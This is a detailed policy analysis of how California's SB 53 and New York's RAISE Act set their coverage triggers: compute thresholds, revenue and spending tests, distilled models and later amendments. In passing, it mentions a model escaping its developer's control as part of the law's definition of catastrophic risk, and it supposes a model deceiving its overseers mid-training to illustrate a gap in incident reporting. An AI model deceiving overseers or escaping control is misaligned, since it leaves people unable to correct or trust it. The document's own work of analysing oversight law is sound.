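The July 8 text used the operation count to select companies, not models. Once a company had trained one model above 10^26 operations, its published safety protocol had to cover its foundation models of every size. The company could leave out models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it decided. For example, a company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then distilled it into a small biology model with 10^24 would have had to include the small model in its protocol or explain how it had ruled out such a risk.

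### The committee adds a revenue test

Under the committee's July amendments, which Wiener accepted, a developer counted as large only if it also had more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The committee's staff took the figure from Anthropic's July 7 proposal for transparency rules. They gave two reasons for the amendment: the working group had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover, and the bill should not burden start-ups.

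Only the second reason supports a revenue test. The working group mainly objected that compute indicates little about risk, and revenue indicates even less. Because a developer had to meet both conditions, adding the revenue test could only exempt companies from the bill. It exempted those that could afford a very large training run but earned less than $100 million a year, which in practice meant start-ups with rich investors.

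Neither trade group letter in the July analysis includes a request for a revenue test. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce instead argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Like the working group, it cited DeepSeek as an example of an influential small developer. It also warned Wiener against returning to SB 1047's test based on money spent on computing.

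The coalition's position had shifted since 2024, when it complained that SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause gave companies almost no certainty. It now faulted SB 53 for relying on a measure that "ignores a model's capabilities". The two complaints are compatible, because the coalition suggested that SB 53 anticipate national or international benchmarks for evaluating models, and agreed benchmarks would have given companies the certainty that SB 1047's clause lacked. But nobody had agreed on such benchmarks yet, and the coalition offered no wording that the legislature could have adopted that summer.

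### The September rewrite

The September 5 text raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and counted the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a rich company could no longer avoid the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with few sales. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists the higher threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It does not identify who raised which concern.

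Some of the changes match objections in the coalition's July letter. The coalition had complained that the bill never defined "frontier model" and treated every foundation model as one. The September text defined the term and excluded foundation models that used 10^26 operations or fewer. The coalition had also objected to letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer", and the September text removed that power.

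The $500 million figure is harder to trace. In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the recent amendments but repeated that the bill should focus on risk instead of size, and cited the $500 million threshold as part of the problem. Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies in its letter of support but didn't ask for a particular number. A higher threshold benefits companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but neither analysis records a request from one.

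The staff describe all of this as narrowing, but the new text also brought in some companies that the July amendments had left out. In July, a company below the revenue threshold had no duties at all. In September, revenue only determined how many duties a frontier developer had. Consider three companies that have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

- With $50 million in revenue, a company had no duties under the July amendments and has basic duties under the enacted law.
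- With $300 million, it had every duty in July and has only the basic ones now.
- With $800 million, it has every duty under both versions.

Dropping the smaller models was a bigger loss for anyone worried about capability. The small biology model described earlier now falls outside the developer's safety framework, however dangerous it is. The law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models. Its whistleblower chapter is broader because it still defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size, so an employee responsible for managing such risks at a frontier developer is protected when reporting a grave danger from the small biology model.

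### What the enacted definitions cover

The definitions in force, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, start with the model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment) or other material modification by the developer. The committee's July amendments introduced this rule. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning:

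8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The two stages pass the threshold only when combined. The definition does not mention operations that another model uses to generate training data, so it leaves open how to treat distillation.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the natural reading, the developer must itself use that much computing power. On that reading, a start-up that uses 10^23 operations to adapt a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 is not a frontier developer, even though the adapted model is above the threshold.

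This wording replaces SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning and is more lenient. Under SB 1047's final version, a company that added 9 × 10^25 operations to another company's covered model would have become responsible for the result, because it would have passed both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost. SB 53 doesn't cover that company. The trade groups also wanted the law to state clearly that the original developer has no duties for models that others have substantially modified, but the enacted text doesn't say so.

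The words "intends to use" mean that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run meant to pass 10^26 operations, not months later when the run reaches that total. The company can tell this from its own training plan, whereas SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause would have required it to forecast benchmark scores. The company must already respect the whistleblower protections during the run. Its duty to report incidents is less clear then, because that duty concerns frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model deceived its overseers halfway through training, the developer could argue that it was not yet a frontier model.

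A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53's main duties concern catastrophic risk, the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

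| Matter | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Report at a model's release | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Nothing further |
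| Models used inside the company | No separate duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nor about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the safety chapter | Up to $1 million per violation |

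The provision in the last row considerably weakens the lower tier. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue must publish a report and disclose incidents, but the chapter's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. Unless another law supplies a penalty, the only rules with much force against a smaller developer are the whistleblower rules, which employees can enforce in court.

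### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

The committee's July amendments did add capability to the bill, but as part of the duties. Staff had noticed that leading companies already used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company takes extra precautions. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning level for helping with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

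The July amendments required large developers to publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they would tell whether a model had reached one, and what they would do if one had. The staff argued that outside experts could then test models against the same thresholds and check the developers' claims.

The amendments also treated a model's first crossing of a threshold as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days. This was the closest SB 53 came to a capability-based trigger, because a test result alone would have required the developer to notify the state, even if it hadn't released the model. The enacted list of critical safety incidents doesn't include threshold crossings.

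A large frontier developer must still explain in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law doesn't specify any tests or minimum thresholds. But a developer can face a penalty for not following its own framework, so if it publishes a threshold, it must do what it promised when a model reaches that threshold.

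Suppose two companies, each with $2 billion in revenue, test new models for help with making pathogens and get the same worrying result. The first company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model and must apply the safeguards its framework prescribes. The second used 6 × 10^25 and has never trained a larger model, so it has no duties under SB 53 despite its revenue and the test result.

Leaving capability tests to developers' frameworks avoids most of the problems with SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause. A developer chooses tests that suit its models and replaces them when they become too easy. Courts don't have to decide whether two sets of scores are "similar", because the scores don't determine which companies the law covers. The approach also roughly follows the working group's advice to use compute as a first filter and then look more closely.

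The drawback is that the developer assesses its own models more closely and also sets the standard. A company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards can choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. If a model gets near the threshold, the company can revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can still openly set a lax threshold despite the main checks, which are public criticism, the ban on misleading statements, and a requirement to describe how the framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices.

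### From regulation to recommendation

The July 8 text would have allowed the Attorney General to issue regulations redefining "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The committee's staff believed that the new definition could include thresholds based on model capabilities, which the state could then have adopted without another vote in the legislature.

The Attorney General could apply the definition only to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". That could have included a rich company whose model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, matched the frontier, but not a start-up with an identical model. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or those far behind the frontier, might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them.

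The coalition objected to this power, arguing that an office without technical expertise should not decide whom the law covers. It also complained that the power was tied to developer size when a capability-based approach might be more appropriate. The coalition thus wanted capability to count for more but opposed the only provision that could have quickly added it as a criterion. It suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might keep the definition current more reliably.

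The September text gave the review to the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computer projects. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them. The text also dropped the duty to send a proposal about dangerous smaller developers, keeping only the legislature's finding that such developers might one day require another law. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary of the September text still included an outdated statement from Wiener that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope.

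### What the Department must consider

By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the Department must advise the legislature on whether to change the definition of a frontier model or of either tier of developer. The committee's September analysis says that the Department may propose criteria based on capabilities. But three of the factors that the law requires it to consider are practical: definitions should be simple, companies should be able to apply them early, and outsiders should be able to verify them. The table compares the main kinds of trigger on each of these three factors.

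| Factor | Operation count | Revenue | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training or release | Yes, from the training plan | Yes, from last year's accounts | Only a forecast before training; a result before release |
| Simple | One total, with some doubt about what to include | The simplest | Someone must choose tests and passing scores |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Roughly, from estimates; precisely only with the developer's records | Yes, if the company publishes its accounts | Yes, if they have access to the model |

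The first two factors favor the law's existing tests. The first is whether a company can know its status before it begins "to train or deploy" a model. A capability-based trigger can partly satisfy this factor because test results can be ready before release, but the law also states a preference for earlier determinations where possible, which favors the operation count. Capability tests have an advantage only on verifiability.

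These three factors closely follow the working group's criteria for comparing thresholds. None of them concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The law requires definitions to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature, which lets the Department consider danger, but the stated goal for "frontier model" is to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

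A definition that follows the frontier can stop covering models that are still dangerous. If the largest training runs reach 10^28 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 will be far behind the frontier, and the Department would have good reason to recommend a higher threshold. But that model might be just as able to help with a weapon as when it was new. SB 1047's final version would have guarded against this by tying its compute threshold to significant risk instead of the frontier.

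Federal law could also change the kind of trigger. The July text only required the Attorney General to consider similar federal thresholds. Under the enacted law, the Department "shall align" its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a capability-based definition, the Department would have to start from it, even though the practical factors favor compute. If Congress chose a higher operation count, the same rule would push California toward covering fewer models.

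The Department must also consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. In 2026, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions through an online form that closed at the end of May. It said it might publish the responses with respondents' names. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first recommendations as due on January 1, 2027, and showed no filing as of August 2026.

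Even a prompt recommendation would take time to become law. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature and came into force the following January. On the same schedule, a change recommended at the start of 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after Newsom signed the original definition. Reason Foundation estimates that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, by January 2028 a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025 using about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold.

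## How did New York's RAISE Act set its trigger, and why was it rewritten?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, so it had no American frontier law to copy. The sponsors combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million minimum cost, as SB 1047 had, and added tests for distilled models and for a developer's total spending on computing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* reports votes totaling 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Hochul nonetheless insisted on California's definitions, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that removed every test based on the cost of computing.

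### The definitions of June 2025

In the text that passed, as published by the New York State Senate, a model could count as a frontier model in two ways. The first, as in SB 1047, was that the developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The second was that someone had produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, and the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

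The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Accredited colleges and universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties.

"Compute cost" meant the developer's reasonable assessment of what the final training run would cost at average published cloud prices. Abandoned runs and small experiments therefore didn't count, whereas SB 1047 had left that question open.

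The spending test made a difference only to a company whose frontier models were all distilled, because anyone who had trained a model of the first kind had already spent over $100 million on that model alone. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with Senator Andrew Gounardes, explained this in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a month before the vote. He said a company could become a large developer by training one model above the main threshold, by distilling twenty models at $5 million each, or by some combination of the two.

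Bores expected the law to cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. He had set the threshold at $100 million because critics of earlier bills feared that those bills would cover start-ups. He exempted academic research because he thought the bill's real target was commercial pressure to skip a safety plan, and he didn't see that pressure in universities.

### How the distillation test worked

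A smaller model counted as a frontier model under the distillation test if it met four conditions:

1. The larger "teacher" model was itself above 10^26 operations and $100 million.
2. The developer used the teacher, or its outputs, to train the smaller model by supervised learning, which means training on examples of the desired answer.
3. The smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's.
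4. The computing for the smaller model's final training run cost more than $5 million.

If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The distillation test therefore covered models trained with as little as 1/28 of the compute in the main threshold.

A laboratory might train a flagship model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $278 million, and have it generate a large set of worked answers. The laboratory might then use those answers to train a much smaller model that performs nearly as well, with 5 × 10^24 operations and at a cost of about $6.9 million. The small model would be a frontier model under the second definition, so before using or releasing it the laboratory would need a safety protocol and safeguards against critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or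 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The laboratory couldn't release the small model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

A rival reaches the same scores by collecting better data and training on it with 8 × 10^25 operations. This costs about $111 million, sixteen times as much as the distilled model. The rival's model isn't a frontier model, because it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and wasn't distilled from a frontier model. The $111 million therefore doesn't count toward the spending test, which counted only money spent on frontier models. The rival has no duties, although its model is just as capable and dangerous.

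With a test based on a model's origins, nobody has to choose benchmarks for the whole industry. Such a test is also a reasonable guess about where cheap, capable models come from, since copying a strong model is usually easier than matching it independently. But the test still depended partly on capability, through a third condition inside the definition of "knowledge distillation". That condition closely resembled SB 1047's deleted equivalent-capability clause and had the same gaps, because the bill named no benchmark and didn't define "similar".

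New York's version would have been easier to apply. Under SB 1047's clause, a developer would have had to forecast, before training, how its model would compare with a hypothetical model of 2024. New York's clause compared the new model with one particular teacher model. Both models already existed, and the main duties did not begin until the developer was about to use or release the new one, so the developer could run the same tests on both. It could also argue that its smaller model was too weak to count. According to o3-pro, an OpenAI model that Mowshowitz consulted, probably no existing model met the $5 million floor. The possible exception was Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, though it was debatable whether its capabilities were close enough to those of Anthropic's larger models.

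Other gaps were unrelated to capability. The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a model distilled from the laboratory's $6.9 million model would have fallen outside the law no matter how much it cost or how well it performed. It was also unclear whether the cost of having the teacher write the training examples counted. A teacher with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens, which costs about $2.8 million at the same chip price and efficiency. If training the smaller model then cost $4 million, the whole project would have cost $6.8 million, but the final training run alone would have been under the floor.

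The first two conditions also depended on facts that companies tend to keep private. A company that trained on answers bought from a competitor might not know whether the competitor's model had passed 10^26 operations. If a state suspected the company of distillation, it would have needed evidence of where the company's training data came from.

### A test written for DeepSeek

Bores said that he had added the distillation test "largely in response to DeepSeek", whose cheap and capable models had attracted wide attention early in 2025. Without the test, he told the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, the bill would not have covered companies like DeepSeek at all. He conceded that it might still miss the model that had drawn the attention. By his account, DeepSeek had trained that model on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, which had used fewer than 10^26 operations and so didn't qualify as a teacher model.

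A future DeepSeek would probably have been exempt too, because of the spending test. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had put the cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. If a company distilled a true frontier model at that price, the result would count as a frontier model, but the company would have had to do this 17 times to reach the $100 million that made it a large developer covered by the law. Bores's example of twenty models shows that he understood this. Yet he also said that a future model like DeepSeek's would have "all these requirements", which would have been true only if its developer had made many such models or had also trained a full-sized frontier model.

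In practice, the test would mainly have extended the big laboratories' duties to their own smaller models. This was still useful, because otherwise a laboratory could have released a cheaper copy of a dangerous flagship model without taking any of the precautions required for the original. But the test did little about newcomers. Mowshowitz got a forecast from o3-pro that about six more companies would have distilled models costing over $5 million by 2029, but it does not show how many of them would have spent enough to have any duties.

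### From the March draft to the June text

Bores introduced the Assembly version on March 5, 2025, according to the copy on the New York State Senate's website, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27. By then, the leading AI companies had seen two drafts, one in autumn 2024 and one that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bores said some companies had engaged in detail, while Californian venture capital groups had declined to and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

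The New York State Senate's March text counted any distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost. The $5 million figure was in the definition of a large developer, which required a company to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. By June the sponsors had moved the figure to the test for distilled models, where Bores had already placed it in his interview.

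The move mostly helped the large laboratories, which no longer had to treat every cheap distilled copy as a frontier model. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article thought the floor was important for companies outside the AI industry, such as a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and whose intern then distilled a frontier model for a couple of hundred dollars. That fund would not have been covered under either version, because its specialized models weren't frontier models and the money spent on them didn't count.

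The sponsors also dropped a duty that applied before training. The March text required a company to write and publish a safety protocol before training a model that would make it a large developer. The June text applied only to companies that had already trained a frontier model.

Another deletion made the spending test harder to enforce. The March text required large developers to report their total compute costs to the Attorney General every year, alongside an independent audit. The state needed the total to set fines, which could reach 5 percent of it for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The June text replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and removed the audits and the annual reports. This left the state without a regular way to learn which companies had spent more than $100 million.

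These deletions match some of the complaints in R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a May 12 letter from eight trade and policy groups, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. The groups objected to the audits and to fines tied to a company's computing budget, and worried about liability for what customers do with a model. They did not ask for different thresholds. On coverage, they complained that the bill would regulate developers across the country, even those without direct business ties to New York, and that it exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. They asked why any models should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous. This objection has some merit, since a university's model can cause the same harm as a company's. But Bores had based the academic exemption on researchers' incentives, and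 never argued that their models were harmless.

The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers and had opposed SB 1047, came closer to criticizing the trigger when it complained of "outdated metrics", probably meaning the compute count.

Most of the public campaign concerned start-ups. In June the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a memo saying that New York's AI bills "go far beyond targeted oversight" (City & State, 2025). Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and had spent over $100,000 on digital advertising since the start of June. The Chamber of Progress called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Mowshowitz answered that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. He was right, or very nearly so,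 because the bill imposed no duties on a company until it had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, wrote in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* that smaller start-ups could keep competing because the bill applied to "the biggest companies".

### Hochul's negotiations

Both houses passed the bill on June 12, but Hochul received it only in December, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025). In the meantime, California enacted SB 53.

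Bores had expected the text to change. He told Labenz that a chapter amendment could still replace the definition of a frontier model after the bill passed, and that he would be happy to "swap that out" if industry and academics could agree on a better one.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused. They eventually accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some stronger duties back in.

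Route Fifty lists the spending test among the sponsors' main losses. They had wanted the test because many AI developers raise billions from investors but earn little, and because Chinese developers generally have lower revenue. The sponsors also gave up the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) reports that she also said the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". President Trump had just issued an executive order meant to block state AI laws, so she had good reason to show that two large states could agree.

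The complaint about specificity applies more to the bill's duties than to its trigger. Terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" were vague, and Hochul's stated remedy was a requirement to publish safety frameworks with standardized criteria. The thresholds of 10^26 operations, $100 million and $5 million were already precise. Only the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" left real doubt about which models the law covered, and lawmakers could have deleted it without adding a revenue test.

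Alignment with California explains the new trigger much better. A company that must decide whether it is a frontier developer would rather do so once than separately for each state. Bores had accepted this argument in the spring, when he told Labenz that one standard was "way better". He had previously copied a Californian law on workers' inventions word for word and won the technology industry's support for it. He also told Labenz that state laws could not conflict until one state had passed a frontier law, and by December California had done so. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment for reducing the patchwork of state rules, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York for harmonizing its law with existing rules.

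Other explanations are inferences. Berman and Oberfield, both lawyers, thought that business concerns had weighed heavily with the governor. The response from start-up investors is consistent with that. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized "the unique needs of Little Tech", though it still feared a regulatory patchwork. Replacing a spending test with a revenue test helps well-funded start-ups that earn little. But the network's thanks don't show that it asked for the change, and Hochul would have arrived at the same definitions by copying California's law.

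### The 2026 amendment

Lawmakers introduced the agreed changes in January 2026. The Assembly passed the Senate's version, S 8828, on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that uses SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

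| | March 2025 draft | June 2025 text | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for a frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same | Over 10^26 operations at any cost |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | No separate test |
| Who has the full duties | Trained a frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million in total | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
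| Who has lighter duties | Companies about to become large developers | Nobody | All other frontier developers |
| Exempt academic research | At any accredited college | At any accredited college | At accredited colleges in New York, plus Empire AI |

Under the amended law, the laboratory's distilled model from the earlier example, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, is no longer a frontier model. The operations used to train a teacher model don't count toward the total for a newly trained student. The law therefore treats the distilled model like the rival's independent model and covers neither.

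In other respects the amendment covers more. Training a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic costs about $76 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is below the cost floor in the June text, so that text would not have covered it. Under the amendment, the model's developer has at least the lighter duties, though, as in California, only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking them.

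Under the narrower academic exemption, a private university in another state that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would not be exempt. It would count as a large frontier developer if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. The June text would have exempted it as long as the work was academic research. This case is probably theoretical, because few universities could afford to train such a model at current prices.

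Between the two signatures, New York's statute still contained the original tests, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) pointed out in January. The law was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after enactment, and the amendment postponing it to January 1, 2027, came eight days later. On a literal reading, the distillation and spending tests were therefore in force for about a week.

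### What New York kept, and who can change the definitions

New York differs from California in what covered companies must do. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred, instead of California's 15 days. A large frontier developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the June text.

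The sponsors also gained a regulator they had not originally wanted, having promoted the bill in their op-ed as creating no new regulatory body. The amendment sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and large frontier developers pay for it. Each of these developers must file a disclosure statement every two years naming its significant owners and contacts, and can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing one. In the New York State Senate's announcement of the signing, the sponsors listed the office first among the protections that went beyond California's law.

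The disclosure statements partly fix a weakness of the June text. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone will be able to see which developers consider themselves covered. The list won't show whether a missing company earns too little to be covered, trained with too few operations, or is breaking the law, but a competitor or journalist who doubts that the company should be missing can ask about it.

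The office has no express power to change the definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking authority as broad, which is true of its authority over companies' duties. The office may write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. It could probably use these powers to clarify a definition, such as by saying whether operations used to generate training data count toward the total. Changing 10^26 to another number, or adding a capability test, would contradict the statute instead of implementing it. Where the legislature wanted the office to go further, it granted the power explicitly, as it did in letting the office designate federal reporting rules that companies can follow in place of New York's.

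The office can only recommend changes to the trigger. From January 2028 it must publish an annual report, which may include suggested updates to the law. California's Department of Technology must start giving similar advice a year earlier. New York copied the wording of California's definitions but did not link its law to California's, so if California changes its threshold, New York's will stay the same until New York's legislature passes another bill.

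## What changes when a law counts a developer's revenue or its total compute spending?

New York's lawmakers first applied the RAISE Act's full duties to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. They then copied California's rule, which applies the full duties to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

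Spending on training compute indicates how committed a company is to frontier models. Revenue is only a rough guide to whether it can afford to comply, since a laboratory with no customers but $3 billion from investors can afford to as well. Neither figure measures what a model can do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes California's law as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", but only the operation count relates to a model's power or expense.

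### How a company crosses the revenue line

Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue of Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, therefore counts, so DeepMind's own sales don't matter. An investor with a large stake but no control is not an affiliate. The definitions don't explain "control", so lawyers could argue either way about whether a cloud company that owns 40 percent of a laboratory and appoints two of its directors is an affiliate.

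The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it lags behind a company's growth. Suppose a laboratory with a frontier model earns $15 million in January 2026 and its revenue grows by 10 percent a month. By December it earns about $43 million a month, a rate of $514 million a year, but its total for 2026 is only $321 million. It therefore has only the basic duties throughout 2027, when it earns about $1 billion. The full duties begin in January 2028, even if it has been selling the same model the whole time.

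An acquisition can have the same effect. If a company with $50 billion in revenue buys the laboratory in June 2027, the full duties probably apply immediately, although the wording is unclear about whether a new affiliate's revenue from the previous year counts.

New York's spending test had no such lag. A company that had trained a full-sized frontier model had already spent over $100 million on it, so it became a large developer as soon as training ended. The total also never reset, so a company that trained one such model and then abandoned frontier work would have remained a large developer permanently. Under the revenue test, by contrast, a company returns to the basic duties the year after its revenue falls to $500 million or less.

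The $500 million revenue threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, so more companies will pass it as the AI market grows. By contrast, a spending threshold, like SB 1047's cost floor, covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper.

### Five developers under both tests

The table applies New York's spending test of June 2025 and California's current revenue test to two real developers and three hypothetical ones. Training costs assume 16-bit arithmetic on H100 chips at $2 an hour. For DeepSeek's V3, the table instead uses the cost that interviewer Nathan Labenz recalled when he spoke to the RAISE Act's sponsor.

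| Developer | Training | Revenue with affiliates | Spending test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (real) | Assumed above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Far above $500 million | Full duties | Full duties |
| Well-funded laboratory (hypothetical) | 3 × 10^26 operations, $417 million | $5 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| DeepSeek, for its V3 model (real) | About $6 million | Not needed for the result | No duties | No duties |
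| Private university in California (hypothetical) | 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $167 million | $4 billion | Exempt for academic research | Full duties |
| Small firm that distills a frontier model (hypothetical) | 5 × 10^24 operations, $7 million | $30 million | No duties | No duties |

The revenue and compute-spending tests give different results for the laboratory and the university. The laboratory has trained a larger model than the university and could easily pay for a safety framework, but California gives it only the basic duties, and the safety chapter sets no fine for breaking them. California requires the university to write a framework because tuition and hospital fees count as revenue. New York's original text had an academic exemption that covered the university, and Cooley notes that California has none.

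DeepSeek falls outside both tests because its model used too few operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4 percent of the threshold. Suppose DeepSeek trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $278 million, and earned $200 million a year. The spending test would have given it full duties, but the revenue test gives it only the basic ones. Alibaba Cloud would have full duties under the revenue test for an identical model, because revenue from its parent's online shopping business counts.

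DeepSeek's practice of publishing its models for download would help it stay below a revenue threshold. A company that gives a model away may earn little from it however many people use it, so a revenue test is less likely to cover that company than one that sells access to an equally capable model. A legislator worried about misuse might prefer the reverse, since a developer can cut off a paying customer but can't recall a downloaded copy.

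A foreign developer could also dispute whether a state law applies to it. Cooley explains that New York's act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's act has no express territorial limit, but California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply beyond its borders.

The small distilling firm is the most troubling case for anyone concerned with capability, because its model may nearly match the frontier model it learned from. The firm spent $7 million on compute, far below New York's $100 million threshold. Under the revenue test, it could earn $10 billion and still have no duties, because it never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

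### Avoiding the tests, and checking them

Revenue is hard to hide, and hardly any company would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework. A company close to the revenue threshold could still move a contract from December to January or choose a favorable accounting method. For example, if customers pay a cloud provider $600 million for a laboratory's model and the provider keeps a fifth, the laboratory's revenue might be $600 million or $480 million. The statute refers to "gross revenues" without defining them, which probably favors the higher figure.

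A corporate group may find it easier to avoid the compute threshold than the revenue threshold, because California adds up affiliates' revenue but has no matching rule for their computing. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The model's total is 1.3 × 10^26, yet each company can argue that it is not a frontier developer because it didn't itself use more than 10^26. If they are right, the group's revenue doesn't matter. A court might well treat the two companies as one, especially if the group had no other reason to divide the work.

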